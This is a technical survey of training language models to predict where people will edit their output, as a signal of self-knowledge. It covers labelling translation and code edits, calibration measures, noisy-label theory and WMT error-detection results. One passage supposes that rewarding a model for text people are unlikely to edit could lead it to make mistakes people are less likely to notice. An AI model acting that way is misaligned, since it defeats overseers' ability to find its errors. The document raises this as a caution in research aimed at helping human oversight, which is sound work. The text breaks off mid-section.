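# Predicted Human Edits as a Training Signal for Model Self-Knowledge

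## How human edits become labels for a model's mistakes

Language models write text and computer code that people then revise. Comparing the draft with the revised version shows where a person made changes, and editing software can record them. Researchers have used such records to build predictors that mark the places in new output that a person will probably change. A further idea is to train the model that wrote the output on these predictions, so that it learns which parts of its own work are likely to be wrong. This idea draws on machine translation research, where people were counting corrections to machine drafts in the 1990s, and on newer work with programmers who correct generated code.

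### From a revision to labels

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) includes a machine translation of an Arabic sentence. Part of it read "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies". An editor, who could consult human translations of the same sentence, changed this to "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies".

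To label this pair, a program first splits both versions into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, but this example uses whole words for simplicity. The program then finds the shortest series of deletions, insertions and replacements that turns the draft into the revision. Here it takes six edits, which delete the three words "situation of the" and insert the three words "condition of the". The program labels a draft word "kept" if it paired the word with an identical one in the revision, and "changed" if it deleted or replaced the word. Translation researchers call these labels OK and BAD.

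| Draft | the | situation | of | the | matter | is | linked | to | the | dead | bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | kept | changed | changed | changed | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |

Even here, the program's choice of which "the" to keep is somewhat arbitrary, because deleting "the situation of" would have taken the same number of edits as deleting "situation of the".

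The table also has no place for the words the editor added. One remedy is to label the gaps between words. Under the rules in WMT's *Shared Task* (2019), a competition at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, a sentence of N words gets 2N+1 labels, one for each word and one for each gap, including the gaps at either end. The eleven words above would get 23 labels. Four would be BAD: the three deleted words and the gap before "dead", which gets one label however many words are missing there. By 2022 the organisers had dropped the gap labels. WMT (2022) assigned a missing word's error to the token on its right, and added an artificial token at the end of each sentence for words missing there. Under that convention "dead" counts as changed, although the editor never touched it.

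Moved phrases cause more trouble, because the 2019 rules treat a move as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) give an example in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. A system translated a Romanian sentence as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", and an editor changed it to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". The date moved to the front, and the published labels mark every word of the draft as an error, including "Serbian" and "troops". By a hand count that treats punctuation as tokens, replacing every word where it stands takes twelve edits, but an equally short set of edits keeps "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing". Three annotators marked errors in the same sentence directly, and the only words a majority marked were "Austria",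 "in" and "withdrawal".

Once someone has fixed these conventions, labelling requires no further judgement. In *IndicQE-APE*, a collection of translation data mostly for South Asian languages, Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) recomputed published labels using only the drafts and the revisions. Across 633,988 tokens, 37% of them BAD, their labels agreed with the published ones at a Matthews correlation of 0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest for Malayalam, at 0.898. A single written word in Malayalam can express what takes several words in English, so one wrong ending makes the whole word BAD even if the rest of it is correct.

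The same comparison works for programs. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) took programs that had failed their tests and had two stronger models propose repairs. Of the repairs that passed every test, they chose the one that changed or inserted the fewest lines, though a smaller repair may exist. In one program written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the repair replaced a single token, a ">=" on the third line. A token counts as kept only if it matches the repaired version and nothing was inserted immediately before it, which is similar to WMT's later rule for insertions. A line counts as kept only if all its tokens do. These model-written edits stand in for the edits a careful and economical programmer would make, so comparing these results with results from human revisions calls for some caution.

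### Edit rate, edit likelihood and generation probability

Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of writing from scratch. The edit rate is a simple measure of how much post-editing a text needed: the number of edits divided by the length of the text in words. Snover and colleagues, who defined the measure, divided by the length of reference translations (independent human versions) and counted moving a whole phrase as one edit. Later work usually divides by the length of the revised text. *OpenKiwi* (2019), which describes software for judging translations, gives an example with four insertions, one deletion and three replacements. The revised text has twelve words, so the rate is 8/12, or 67%.

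For the sentence about the dead bodies, the rate is 6/11, or 55%, if a move does not count as a single edit. If it does, the same revision takes only two edits, moving "situation of the" in front of "dead" and then replacing "situation" with "condition", so the rate is 2/11, or 18%.

The edit rate also depends on what the draft is compared with. Snover and colleagues found that it averaged 49.6% when they compared machine output with the nearest of four existing human translations, but 33.5% when they compared it with a version that an editor had made by correcting the output itself. Much of the difference between a draft and someone else's good translation is therefore only a difference in wording. The editors in that study were coached to make few changes. The researchers observe that without coaching, editors would have done whatever took least effort, such as pasting in one of the existing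 translations, and the rates would have been much higher. An edit label therefore depends on the editor's instructions as well as on the draft.

A single revision shows only whether each token was changed, but several revisions of the same draft give something closer to a probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had six programmers correct each of several generated programs, then calculated the fraction who had changed each token. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) counted how many of up to six professional editors had altered each word of a translation, and found that the editors often disagreed. The *edit likelihood* of a piece of output is the probability that a person will change or delete it. Its *error probability* is the probability that it is wrong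 for the task as stated, whether or not anyone changes it. The two can differ, for instance because people also edit for taste.

A token's *generation probability* is a third quantity, easily confused with the other two. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The generation probability is the one it assigned to the token it wrote. Researchers often use the negative logarithm, −log p(token | preceding text), called surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens. An improbable token need not be a mistake, and a fluent but false statement can get a high probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a model naming a new variable has many good names to choose from, so each gets a low probability.

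*Quality estimation* is the task of predicting how good a translation is, or which of its words are wrong, without a correct translation to compare it with. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) list its practical uses in *MLQE-PE*, a large collection of translations with ratings and revisions: deciding whether a translation can go out as it is, flagging passages that may contain critical mistakes, and estimating how much work a human reviser will have. Some systems return one score for a sentence, while others return error spans, the stretches of text they predict are wrong.

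### What self-knowledge would be good for

Self-knowledge here means a model's ability to identify which parts of its own output are wrong, with probabilities that match how often such parts are wrong. It implies nothing about awareness. Gros and Devanbu tested for it directly by prompting a model to review a program it had written and return a number between 0 and 1 for each line.

Predicted edits appeal to users because they can save time when checking code. A fast typist produces perhaps ten to twenty lines of code a minute, by Gros and Devanbu's estimate, while a model can produce thousands, which is faster than anyone can read. A single score for the whole program does not help much, because if a program that is 90% likely to be right fails, the user still has to search all of it. The programmers whom Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed mostly disliked that design for this reason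 and wanted to know where to look.

An overseer, meaning a person or system responsible for checking a model's work, has the same problem with higher stakes, and it gets worse as models take on work that people cannot easily check. Error probabilities for particular passages would help the overseer decide which ones to check. Suppose that checking a line takes one minute and a missed error wastes fifty. If a check always finds the error, checking saves time on average whenever the error probability is above 2%. This rule is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about two in every hundred lines given a 2% probability contain an error.

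### Scoring a forecaster

That last property is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the tokens a forecaster gives a 30% chance of being changed do change. Five words from the earlier example illustrate how the usual measures work. Under the later WMT convention, "dead" is the only one of the five that counts as changed, so the base rate, the overall share of changed words, is 1/5 or 0.2. The table gives three invented sets of forecasts.

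| Word | Outcome | Constant | Selective | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linked | kept (0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| to | kept (0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| the | kept (0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| dead | changed (1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| bodies | kept (0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.386 |
| **Brier skill score** | | 0 | 0.20 | −1.41 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
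| **Area under the ROC curve** | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², and lower is better. For the five selective forecasts, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01. They add up to 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.64/5 = 0.128.

Whether 0.128 is good depends on how often words change. If only one word in fifty changed, anyone could score about 0.02 by always predicting 2%. The Brier skill score therefore compares a forecaster with a baseline that always predicts the base rate p, the share of words that change. The baseline is off by 1 − p on the words that change and by p on the rest, so its Brier score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The skill score is the share of this error that a forecaster removes, which for the selective forecasts is (0.16 − 0.128)/0.16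 = 0.20. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and there is no lower limit. Gros and Devanbu mention that other forecasting fields, such as seasonal weather prediction, conventionally regard 0.05 as desirable, so 0.20 is respectable.

Expected calibration error tests the match between forecasts and frequencies more directly. One sorts the forecasts into buckets, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, takes the gap in each bucket between the average forecast and the share of words that changed, and averages the gaps, weighting each bucket by the number of words in it. The selective forecasts fill three buckets. Three words at 0.1, none of them changed, contribute 3/5 × 0.1 = 0.06. The word at 0.6 contributes 0.12 and the word at 0.5 contributes 0.10, for a total of 0.28. (With five words this is mostly noise, since a bucket with one word in it can only show a frequency of 0 or 1. Real evaluations use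 thousands.)

The constant forecasts have the lowest calibration error in the table. All five fall into one bucket, where the average forecast and the share of changed words are both 0.2, so the gap is zero. But because every word gets the same forecast, a reader has no reason to check "dead" before "bodies". Gros and Devanbu call this bucket collapse and ran into it with real predictors, so a low calibration error on its own is weak evidence that a predictor can tell which words will be changed.

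The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen changed word has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen kept word, with ties counting as half. In the selective column, "dead" has a higher forecast than three of the four kept words and a lower one than "the", so the area is 0.75. The inflated forecasts put the words in the same order and also get 0.75, although their skill score is very poor. Faults of that kind are often easy to correct. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a two-parameter logistic curve to a modest sample of labelled cases and uses it to convert the raw forecasts into better ones. It cannot correct a bad ordering, and when the raw forecasts carry little information, it pushes them all towards the base rate.

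### The proposal

Under the proposal, developers first collect human edits, keeping both the model's original text and the edited version. They then train a predictor on the resulting labels to estimate how likely people are to edit each part of an unedited output. Finally, they use these estimates to teach the generating model where it is likely to be wrong.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues described how to collect and predict human edits. Their "edit model" only counted what six people had changed in each of a few fixed programs, so it could not predict edits to a new program. But they noted that products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, already record their suggestions along with programmers' edits to them, and argued that developers could train a general predictor on those records.

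In the teaching step, a developer could train the model to output the predicted probability of an edit next to each passage it writes, or could reward it for writing passages that, according to the predictor, people are unlikely to edit. Only the first method trains self-knowledge in the sense used here. The second might lead the model to make fewer mistakes, or to make mistakes that people are less likely to notice, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model better at identifying them.

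Both forms use the likelihood of an edit as a substitute for the probability of an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues recognized that this could make their own highlights miss mistakes. If a model's mistakes are hard to notice and people never edit them, a predictor trained on those edits will leave the mistakes unmarked.

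## When the probability of an edit equals the probability of an error

A short formula relates the probability of an edit to the probability of an error. It shows how much the two can differ and when a developer can calculate the probability of an error from edits.

### Two ways to get an edit

Let p be the error probability of one token in a draft. If the token is wrong, an editor changes it with probability d (for detection). If it is sound, an editor changes it anyway with probability f (for false alarm). An edit can therefore come about in two ways, with probabilities pd and (1 − p)f, and so

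edit likelihood = pd + (1 − p)f.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same equation for training labels in general. It allows both rates to differ from item to item, as they surely do for edits.

If editors changed every wrong token and no others, d would be 1, f would be 0, and the edit likelihood would equal the error probability. Otherwise the two are equal only when a token is as likely to be wrong and left unchanged as it is to be sound and changed, which means p(1 − d) = (1 − p)f. For d = 0.6 and f = 0.15, this happens at p ≈ 0.27. The edit likelihood overestimates p below that point and underestimates it above.

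Edit probabilities can also rank tokens in the wrong order. Suppose a model writes a short program with a sentence explaining it. The sentence contains an adjective, and the program contains a comparison operator, ">=", that determines what happens in a rare boundary case. People often reword an adjective even if nothing is wrong with it, but few look closely at the operator. The rates in the table are invented.

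| | Adjective | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability, p | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a change if wrong, d | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a change if sound, f | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Edit likelihood** | **0.195** | **0.11** |
| Of 1,000 such tokens: wrong, changed | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong, left alone | 40 | 320 |
| Sound, changed | 135 | 30 |
| Sound, left alone | 765 | 570 |

For the adjective, the edit likelihood is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.195. For the operator, it is 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.11. The operator is four times as likely to be wrong, but people are nearly twice as likely to change the adjective, so a reviewer who follows the edit likelihoods will check the adjective first. The main reason is the operator's low detection rate. If that rate rose to 0.6, the operator's edit likelihood would be 0.27. If its false-alarm rate rose to 0.15 instead, the edit likelihood would be only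 0.17, still below the adjective's 0.195.

### What a predictor learns from edits

Even a good predictor with many edits to learn from would not find the error probability, because of the way developers train such predictors.

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what then happened. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating the true probability. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, the usual training loss for classifiers. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory and gives a theorem for forecasts that draw on information about each item. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected penalty is lowest when every forecast equals the probability of the recorded outcome, here an edit, given that information.

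The Brier score shows this in one line. If a token has edit likelihood e and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is

e(1 − q)² + (1 − e)q² = e(1 − e) + (q − e)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = e. A predictor that gave the operator its probability of an edit, 0.11, would have an expected penalty of 0.098, while one that gave its probability of an error, 0.40, would have an expected penalty of 0.182. Training therefore pushes the forecast away from 0.40, and more data brings it closer to 0.11. Testing the forecast against further edits would not reveal the problem either, because 0.11 is perfectly calibrated for edits.

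### Correcting for constant rates

If d and f are the same for every token, the formula becomes a straight line, f + (d − f)p. As long as d exceeds f, the line rises, so sorting tokens by edit likelihood also sorts them by error probability. One can then solve for p:

p = (edit likelihood − f) / (d − f).

With d = 0.6 and f = 0.15, an edit likelihood of 0.33 gives an error probability of 0.18/0.45 = 0.40. If d equals f, edits carry no information about errors, and the formula divides by zero.

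Epidemiologists know this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, a test of this type detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is (0.053 − 0.031)/(0.941 − 0.031), or 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

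To correct edits this way, experts would have to judge which tokens in a sample are wrong and which are sound, then count how many of each kind the editors had changed. Edwards and colleagues suspect that a lack of such data is the largest barrier to using the method in epidemiology. The rates also have to come from comparable people in comparable conditions, and even highlighting part of a text may change what people edit.

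Using the wrong rates can produce a very inaccurate error probability. With the operator's rates, the adjective's edit likelihood of 0.195 converts to an error probability of 0.97 instead of the true 0.10. With the adjective's rates, the operator's 0.11 converts to −0.09, which is detectable as a mistake because a probability can't be negative.

### Rates that differ from token to token

Edits are an example of noisy labels, the machine learning term for recorded labels that sometimes differ from the true ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sorts models of such noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. In the simplest model, that chance is the same for every item. Under class-conditional noise, each true class has its own rate. For edits, these rates are f, the rate at which sound tokens get the label "changed", and 1 − d, the rate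 at which wrong tokens get the label "kept". The usual requirement for correcting the noise is that the two rates add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to d > f. Correction is therefore still possible in principle when editors miss most errors, as they do with the operator, if they change sound tokens less often than wrong ones.

Many methods can learn from labels with class-conditional noise. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study the case where the chance of a wrong label also depends on the item, for instance because people mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. They find that more data removes only part of the resulting error. The rest is proportional to the amount of noise, and no method that uses only the noisy labels is guaranteed to remove it. They conclude that learning in this setting requires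 either some correctly labelled examples or strong assumptions about the data. Their result is about classification errors, but estimating probabilities involves the same difficulty. With f at 0.05, the operator's edit likelihood of 0.11 could come from a common error that few people catch (p = 0.40, d = 0.2) or a rare error that most people catch (p = 0.075, d = 0.85).

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) studies the case where f is zero. Its examples include medical records that omit many diseases, especially those with mild symptoms, but whose diagnoses are all assumed to be correct. Each recorded case then stands for 1/d actual cases, so at a detection rate of 0.2 each edit would represent five errors, four of which nobody fixed. If d can take any value for any item, nobody can tell a low detection rate from a low error probability.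 If detection depends on fewer features than the errors do, one can group items that share a detection rate and correct each group separately, though fixing the rate within a group still takes some assumption. That might work for edits if detection depended only on, say, the length of the output. It looks less promising for the operator, because its role in a rare boundary case makes a mistake both more likely and harder to notice.

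Other researchers try to estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone, most commonly with anchor points, which are items certain to belong to one class. The edit likelihood equals d at a token that is certainly wrong and f at one that is certainly sound. A poor estimate at a single point can spoil the result, so *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) averages over a group of items that very probably belong to the class. Its guarantees assume that the rates depend only on the true class. Edits probably violate that assumption, and the method would probably overestimate d for other errors, because the tokens most certain to be wrong, such as misspellings, are also the easiest to spot. A developer who measured a detection rate of 0.85 on misspellings and applied it to the operator would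 get p = 0.075 instead of 0.40.

Having several people edit the same draft provides more information than having one person edit it. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023), one noisy label per item is never enough to determine the true labels without further assumptions, but three are enough when there are two classes. A rough explanation is that there are three unknowns, p, d and f, and three editors provide three independent frequencies. The number of editors who change a token can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the frequencies of these four outcomes must sum to one. The argument requires that the editors act independently of each other, given whether the token is wrong, and that d and f differ. If an error is so subtle that people change it no more often than a sound token, additional editors provide no more information about it.

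A developer might settle for ranking items correctly by their probability of error. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking can change when the rates vary between items, and give conditions under which it stays the same. Roughly, labels must be least reliable for items with p near one half, and d + f must never fall as p rises. The second condition fails here, because d + f falls from 0.75 for the adjective to 0.25 for the operator.

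They also consider the case where each item has a single noise rate r below one half, so that misses and false alarms are equally common for that item. An edit likelihood above one half then means an error probability above one half. But reviewers often need a much lower threshold, such as the 2% from the earlier example of a one-minute check. An error probability above t corresponds to an edit likelihood above t + r(1 − 2t). For t = 0.02, this cut-off is 0.116 at a noise rate of 0.1 and 0.212 at a noise rate of 0.2, so the reviewer would need to know the noise rate of each token.

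### The errors people miss

An editor corrects an error only if they notice it and think it worth fixing. A misspelling is easy to see, but someone has to look up a wrong date or an invented reference to find the error, and a program that fails only on empty input looks fine until someone tests that case. Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, describe a system that marks the parts of suggested code a programmer may need to change. They warn that users may miss subtle bugs, and cite research on automation bias, the tendency to overlook faults in the output of automated systems. This concern motivates their system, but they do not measure how often users detect bugs.

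These are also the errors where a warning would help most. The probability that a token is wrong and stays wrong after ordinary editing is p(1 − d), which is 0.04 for the adjective and 0.32 for the operator. If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes fifty, as in the earlier example, an extra check saves an average of two minutes for the adjective and sixteen for the operator, before subtracting the minute spent checking. A higher detection rate makes an edit more likely but a warning less useful, so a predictor of edits tends to flag errors that people would have fixed without it.

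### Errors that do not fit the formula

The formula assumes that every error is in a particular token and that the task as stated determines whether that token is wrong. Real edits often violate these assumptions.

An omission leaves no token to label. If a program lacks a check for empty input, the rule for code described earlier labels the token after the gap "changed", even though that token is correct. A predictor can learn to mark places like this, but a reader who inspects the marked token will find nothing wrong with it.

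A single fault can also have several repairs. If one function returns a length in metres and another expects feet, a programmer can add the conversion to either. If half of all editors change each function, both places have an edit likelihood of 0.5, although the program is certainly wrong. Neither place is wrong by itself, so p has no clear value for either. Gros and Devanbu got definite labels by choosing the smallest successful repair they found, but those labels depend on which repairs they found. When their models produced no successful repair, they compared the program with a reference solution if one existed. For GPT-4o's programs, this comparison marked 65% of the tokens as changed on average, against 39% for repairs written by models. This may be partly because the programs that the models could not repair had more wrong with them.

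Finally, the editor may know things that the model was never told. The models that wrote the repairs for Gros and Devanbu saw longer instructions, details of the failed tests and, where available, the reference solution, none of which the original model had. Gros and Devanbu describe code as failing to match the user's intent rather than as "buggy", partly because the fault may lie in an ambiguous prompt. Or suppose that someone replaces a name in a letter because the recipient changed jobs yesterday. The letter was right for the task as stated, so the edit counts towards f. A model could at best learn that names in such letters often change. That would be useful in a tool like R-U-SURE, which aims to show users what they may want to alter, but it is not knowledge of a mistake. Measuring how often people make such edits would require records from real products.

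### Why edits may still be worth using

Edits have several advantages over other labels. People make them during ordinary work, so a product with many users can collect far more edits than a research team could pay annotators to produce. An edit shows where the problem is, whereas a failed test shows only that something in the program is wrong. The person editing usually has to use or answer for the result, so they have a reason to get it right. Edits also cover faults that no test checks, such as a misleading comment or a correct answer to the wrong question. In many cases there are no tests at all. Gros and Devanbu observe that people who have a model write new code often have only their own prompt to judge it by.

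Annotators also miss errors and mark correct text, so the formula applies to their labels too. A sensible design might use edits for quantity and a smaller expert audit to estimate the rates. Im and Grigas rule out learning from noisy labels alone, so their result allows this. The audit would have to include tokens that nobody changed. In the table, 890 of the 1,000 operators are unchanged, and 320 of those (36%) are wrong. Of the 805 unchanged adjectives, 40 (5%) are wrong. The audit would also have to be large enough to give separate rates for different kinds of token, which is expensive because the errors editors tend to miss are often the ones an expert needs longest to check.

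## Experiments that predict edits to machine translation

Machine translation researchers can test predictors on datasets that record what editors changed in a draft, or on datasets that record what annotators marked as wrong without changing it. Comparing results on the two matters because a predictor that found edits but missed marked errors would be of little use for teaching a model about its mistakes.

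### From post-edits to marked errors

WMT's word-level competitions first used post-edits to label words OK or BAD, and competitors tried to predict those labels from the source text and the machine translation. In 2022 the organisers began to add errors that annotators had marked directly, and by 2025 these had replaced post-edits.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of marking translation errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each error, gives it a category such as punctuation, and grades its severity. A minor error generally lowers the translation's score by 1 point and a major error by 5. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks and grades errors without categorizing them, then rates the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33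 means flawed and 66 means good.

One reason for the change is that WMT already collects these annotations to rank translation systems, so the error-detection task can reuse them. Marked errors also don't require aligning two versions of a sentence, which avoids the trouble with moved phrases in the sentence about the Serbian troops. Severity grades distinguish a misleading mistake from a clumsy phrase, which OK and BAD tags cannot do. But annotators don't write corrections, so the data no longer include what they would have written instead.

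*In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 spans that annotators marked in the output of 48 systems from WMT's 2026 human evaluation, 49.1% of them graded major. At WMT26 (2026), annotators used contrastive ESA, a new version of ESA that showed them three systems' translations at once.

### Taggers that learn from labelled errors

A supervised tagger learns from translations in which people have labelled the errors. XCOMET, the best-known example, starts from a network pretrained on text in many languages. Its developers trained it further on people's ratings of whole sentences and on error spans marked under MQM. It takes the source and the draft translation as input, and its last layer gives each token a probability for each of the labels "OK", "minor", "major" and "critical".

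By default, the software reports only the most probable label for each token. If the probabilities are 0.40 for "OK" and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the three types of error, it reports "OK", even though the chance of an error is 0.60. Sarti and colleagues therefore used the sum of the three error probabilities as a graded score, which made a large difference to their results.

Newer taggers are language models that write out the errors as text. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 to quote each error and give its severity and category. If the quoted words occur more than once in the translation, the model adds neighbouring words until the quotation is unique. Other teams prompt models without fine-tuning them. AIP, a 2025 entry, prompts OpenAI's reasoning models to put numbered tags around errors, with an empty tag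 wherever something is missing.

### Signals from the translation model itself

The second family of methods needs no labelled errors. One runs the translation model on the source again, forces it to produce the existing draft token by token, and records the probabilities it assigns along the way. Surprisal comes directly from the probability of the token in the draft. Entropy depends on all the tokens the model could have written at that point:

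H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

If the model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the entropy is 1 bit whichever one it writes. If it gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is 0.

Monte Carlo dropout requires several runs of the model. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not come to depend on any one part. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run gives a slightly different surprisal for the same token. Sarti and colleagues made ten runs and calculated the average and variance of each token's surprisal.

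Two words can have the same average surprisal but very different variances. Suppose there are three runs instead of ten, and one word has surprisals of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, while another has 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Both average 2.0, but the variance is about 0.007 for the first word and 1.5 for the second. A word with several good synonyms might look like the first, because the model gives it a similar, modest probability in every run. The second word's probability depends heavily on which parts of the network are running, which researchers take as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

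### Scores at WMT in 2025 and 2026

The main measure for error detection in 2025 was an F1 score over characters. Precision (P) is the share of the system's marked characters that the annotator also marked, recall (R) is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the system also marked, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). A correct span with the wrong severity earned half credit. Lavie and colleagues calculated the score in two ways, by pooling all the characters in a language pair and by scoring each segment (a passage of one or more sentences) separately and averaging. The table gives the means over language pairs, in percent.

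| | Characters pooled | Segments averaged |
|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| AIP | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| AutoLQA (fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini) | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| A second human annotator | 47.5 | 71.6 |

Lavie and colleagues conclude that current systems fail to locate errors. The last row seems to support this strongly, but the pooled human average covers scores from 12% to 93%. The highest score is for English to Maasai, where annotators often marked an entire segment as wrong, which makes agreement easy. For English to Japanese, a second annotator reached 12.0% and AIP reached 10.1%. Two people rarely mark the same characters there, so a system can hardly be expected to do much better.

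The ranking of the systems also depends on how the scores are averaged. GemSpanEval leads when characters are pooled, but AIP is far ahead when scores are averaged over segments. In 2026 researchers rescored thirteen systems on the two language pairs with MQM annotations, using four rules for matching predicted spans to annotated ones. A version of AutoLQA built on GPT-4.1-mini came first under all four rules when they averaged over segments, but between eleventh and thirteenth when they pooled. The general-purpose model Qwen3 235B came first under three of the four pooled measures, but between tenth and twelfth under the averaged ones. This is probably because averaging rewards caution, since a system can get full marks for every error-free segment in which it marks no errors.

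Scores also depend on the rule for matching predicted spans to errors. With pooling, AIP's second entry ranked first under exact matching but twelfth under WMT's own 2025 measure. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes an error detector for Arabic dialects, reports a similar but smaller effect. Widening the predicted spans raised the score by 0.0090 under the competition's measure, but by only 0.0019 under a measure that gives partial credit for partial overlap. The extra characters covered more of the errors but made each span less exact.

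For severe errors, the strongest recent models do about as well as a person. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports a recall of 72% and a precision of 68% for Claude Opus 4.6, 68% and 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 65% on both measures for a human annotator. Under another matching rule, both models stayed ahead of the annotator, but GPT-5.2, whose recall had been level with the annotator's, fell nine points behind. These results do not contradict the low character scores of 2025, because they count whole spans and leave out minor errors, on which people agree less. With errors of every severity included, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found a span F1 of at most 0.51 between human annotators on WMT's 2023 data, and 0.39 to 0.44 between people and four language models.

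### Translations that need no editing

In 2026, WMT added a simpler task, detecting error-free segments. According to WMT26, the aim is to find translations that can be published without further human work. A segment counts as error-free if the annotator marked no errors in it and gave it a score of at least 85. The task is close to predicting whether an editor would leave the whole segment alone, though the labels still come from annotators. The organisers ranked entries by the Matthews correlation, which gives no credit to a system that rejects every segment, even if most segments contain errors.

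Any system that marks errors can also take part in this task, since leaving a segment unmarked amounts to predicting that it is error-free. WMT26 converts such entries automatically. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used separate GPT-4.1-mini prompts to check fluency, accuracy and the consistent use of names and terms. They labeled a segment error-free if no errors from the three checks remained after filtering. The consistency check, which reads the whole document, changed only 0.7% of these labels.

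Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, asked GPT-5.4 for a quality score without asking it to name errors. They then had to choose the score above which a segment counts as error-free. The best cut-off on old data might be wrong for the new annotation method, so they accepted lower peak accuracy to get a system whose results change little when the cut-off moves. The organisers summed up the year's results in the subtitle of their findings paper, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

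Even people find it hard to judge which segments contain no error. On the 2023 data, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports an F1 of only 0.10 for agreement between human annotators on this question. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with the annotators significantly better than they agreed with each other, but its F1 was still only 0.15.

Kim and colleagues also found that FACET ranked human translations made by post-editing well above those written from scratch. Across the language pairs where they appeared, post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 among the systems, while translations written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind several machine systems. They suggest that the post-edited text may be more polished, or that the model accepts translations that stay close to the structure of the source and penalises freer ones. If the second explanation is right,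 a result of "no errors" partly reflects a text's resemblance to corrected machine output.

### Fourteen predictors on three datasets

Sarti and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two families. They tested ten signals from inside translation models and four versions of XCOMET, in twelve translation directions, on data of three kinds:

- DivEMT contains Wikipedia-style texts that the model mBART-50 translated from English into six very different languages, among them Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese. One professional translator corrected each translation.
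- The WMT24 data contain translations by the language model Aya23-35B, also in six directions. Annotators marked the errors under ESA and corrected nothing.
- QE4PE contains social media posts and biomedical abstracts that the model NLLB translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Six professionals edited the same drafts in each language, as part of an experiment on how highlights affect translators. Sarti and colleagues used only edits that people had made without highlights.

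They labelled a token as an error if an editor had changed or an annotator had marked at least one of its characters. The main measure was average precision. To calculate it, sort the tokens from most to least suspicious, find the share of errors among the tokens up to and including each true error, and average these shares. In the earlier five-word example, the selective forecasts put "dead", the only changed word, in second place, so the average precision is 1/2. Random sorting gives roughly the base rate of errors.

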